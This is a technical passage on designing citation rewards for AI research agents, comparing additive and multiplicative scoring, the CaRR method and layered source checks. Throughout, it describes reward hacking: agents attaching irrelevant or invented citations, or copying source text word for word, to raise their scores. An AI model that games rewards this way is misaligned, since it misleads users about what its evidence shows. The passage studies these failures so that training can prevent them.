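*DEEPRUBRIC* also weights support at 0.6 and format at 0.4, but its format score rewards citing up to six distinct passages and spreading the citations evenly through the text, as well as using valid identifiers. The citation reward makes up 0.2 of the total, so support can add at most 0.12 and the format score at most 0.08. A rubric, or list of criteria for the answer's content, contributes 0.5, correct formatting 0.2 and sufficient searching 0.1.

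Suppose an answer cites a source for every claim, and all the sources are real but irrelevant. Its support score is 0 and its identifier score is 1, so the citation reward is 0.4. Multiplying the two scores instead would give 0. The table compares this answer with four others, assuming each claim has one citation and needs it.

| Answer | Identifier score | Support score | Weighted sum | Product |
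|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources real, none relevant | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 30% real and supporting, 70% invented | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 90% real and supporting, 10% invented | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 90% real and supporting, 10% real but irrelevant | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| All sources real and supporting | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sum ranks an answer with ten real but irrelevant sources above one with three sources that support their claims and seven invented ones. The product reverses that order. Some readers might prefer the sum's ranking, since seven invented references can do more damage than ten irrelevant ones.

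The 0.4 bonus is less of a problem when every rollout in a group cites only real sources, because it then cancels out within the group and the rollouts' rewards differ only by support.

The bonus does influence training when some rollouts cite sources and others don't. Suppose an agent finds nothing relevant to a claim, and the rest of its answer has no citations. If it leaves the claim uncited, the identifier score is 0. If it attaches any passage from its search results, the score is 1. Under the weights in *DEEPRUBRIC*, that citation can add up to 0.08 to the answer's reward, plus another 0.04 from the formatting reward for including citations. This encourages the agent to cite an irrelevant page when it should admit that it found no evidence. If the scores were multiplied instead of added, both answers would get a citation reward of 0, although the formatting reward would still favour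 the one with citations.

### The cost of multiplying

Multiplying the identifier and support scores gives the model less to learn from when support is rare. Suppose that early in training only one answer in ten contains any supported claim. In 43 percent of groups of eight, every answer has a product of zero, so an answer with ten invented sources gets the same citation reward as one with none. If the scores were added instead, the answer with fewer invented sources would still get a higher reward because of its identifier score.

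The product also gives a smaller signal than the sum when support is low but not zero. If the support score is 0.1, raising the identifier score from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.20 to the sum but only 0.05 to the product. When the citation reward is one part of a larger total, differences in the other parts can easily outweigh 0.05.

How serious this problem is depends on how well the model cites when training starts. DR Tulu could already cite fairly well before reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model had citation precision of 65.3 percent and recall of 51.6 percent on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. Even the underlying Qwen3-8B model, with the same search tools, reached 53.7 and 40.3 percent. Few groups would have contained only unsupported answers, so multiplying the rewards would probably have worked. Multiplying would suit Goyal's model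 less well, because 39 percent of its answers before training had no valid reference.

Developers could start with the sum and switch to the product once most answers cite only real sources. They could also keep the product and add a small existence bonus only in groups where no answer has any support.

The published results don't show which combination is better. Shao and colleagues trained copies of DR Tulu with and without the whole citation reward. On the literature benchmark, whose scores include citation quality, the copy trained with the reward scored 86.4 and the one trained without it scored 86.7. Over the full training run, citation precision rose to 90.5 percent and recall to 71.6 percent, but the citation reward was active for only about a third of that run, and the rubrics rewarded well-evidenced answers throughout. Shao and colleagues say that testing every auxiliary reward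 separately would have required more computing than they had available, so the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are a design choice that no experiment supports.

An agent can also game a support score by copying sentences from its sources word for word. Every claim is then fully supported, but the user gets a collection of excerpts instead of an answer. Shao and colleagues guard against this by having a language model write new rubrics during training, including negative ones that penalise bad habits found in the rollouts.

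### CaRR: credit only for supported facts

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) omits the existence term. Its Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) are for agents answering questions that have one short answer but require working out several other facts first. Before training, a language model breaks each question into single facts, with placeholders for the names the agent has to find.

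For example, a question might ask which hospital published injury statistics for the city whose mayor introduced a helmet law after a cycling accident. This invented question contains three facts: a mayor introduced the law after an accident, the mayor governed a certain city, and a hospital published statistics for that city. A fact earns credit only if it meets three conditions:

1. The final response names every person, place or organisation in the fact.
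2. Text from the cited URLs fully supports the fact with those names filled in.
3. The fact connects to the final answer, either directly or through other supported facts.

The last condition prevents an agent from earning credit for naming a mayor who also introduced a helmet law but governed an unrelated city. The judge reads only text that the agent's tools returned for the cited URLs, such as search extracts and opened pages. An invented URL has no such text, so it can't support a claim.

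The share of facts that meet all three conditions then enters the total reward:

*reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (share of facts / highest share in the group)*

Here "correct" is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an agent names the right hospital, two of its three facts earn credit, and the best rollout in its group earns credit for all three. Its reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9. An agent that names the right hospital but cites only invented URLs still gets 0.7 of a possible 1. A wrong answer gets 0 however good its sources are, because the rest of the reward is multiplied by "correct".

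CaRR denies credit to fabrications without penalising them. Zhang and colleagues pool the text from all the cited URLs and check whether it supports each fact. If the agent cites three good pages and adds five invented ones, the pool contains the same text and the reward doesn't change. Five irrelevant real pages would usually make no difference either. CaRR reads at most 20 cited URLs per answer, which stops an agent from citing pages in bulk, but below that limit extra citations carry no penalty. Developers who want a reference list free of fabrications would still need a penalty or a filter.

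These results measure the accuracy of answers rather than citations. Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter agent with CaRR and a second copy with a reward only for correct answers. With a limit of 128,000 tokens for searches and reasoning, the CaRR agent answered 24.8 percent of questions correctly on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts on the web, and the other copy answered 18.9 percent. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, they scored 56.3 and 51.1 percent. Requiring cited evidence therefore seems to have improved the agent's research. CaRR needs questions with a known answer and a fixed set of supporting facts, so it can't score an open-ended report without changes.

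### Checking existence before support

Even where a support reward would catch most fabricated sources, developers can save money by running the existence check first, because the judge doesn't have to read sources that fail it. The saving depends on how much the model fabricates, so it shrinks as training reduces fabrication. In the cost example with 20,992 citations per training step, reading the sources cost about $105. If 10.1 percent of the links fail, as they did for OpenAI Deep Research, the check saves about $11 per step. If 85.5 percent of the references fail, as they did for Goyal's untrained model, it saves about $90.

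Testing relevance before support saves a few more calls. For every 100 citations by Gemini 3.1 Pro in the study by Onweller and colleagues, about 94 links worked and 81 led to relevant pages. Judging relevance only for the working links, and support only for the relevant pages, takes about 175 calls, compared with 200 for judging both on every citation.

If the filter wrongly rejects a printed book or a court decision, the judge never receives the evidence in it. The filter should therefore check the agent's search log first. A source whose text is in the log can go straight to the judge, even if its page no longer opens. Only citations from outside the log need a web request or a catalogue search.

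Running the checks in order also shows why a citation failed. A support score of 0 could mean that the source doesn't exist, that it covers another topic, or that the agent misread it. Each fault needs a different fix. Developers can stop an agent from inventing sources by restricting its citations to retrieved documents, but this wouldn't help GPT-5.4, whose links nearly all work. That model needs training that rewards it for making claims its sources support.

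With separate verdicts, developers can also give each fault its own penalty. Suppose a supporting source earns 1 point, a confirmed source without readable text earns 0, a real source that doesn't support its claim loses 0.5, and an invented source loses 2. In the helmet answer, the hospital statistics, the accident report and the journal article earn 3 points in total. The page on road resurfacing loses 0.5 and the invented URL loses 2. The article the model recalled from memory earns 0, if the developers overlook its wrong DOI, because the agent never retrieved its text. The total is 0.5. Deleting the invented URL would raise it to 2.5. Deleting the page on road resurfacing instead would raise it to 1, whereas the same deletion lowers the score under Goyal's formula.
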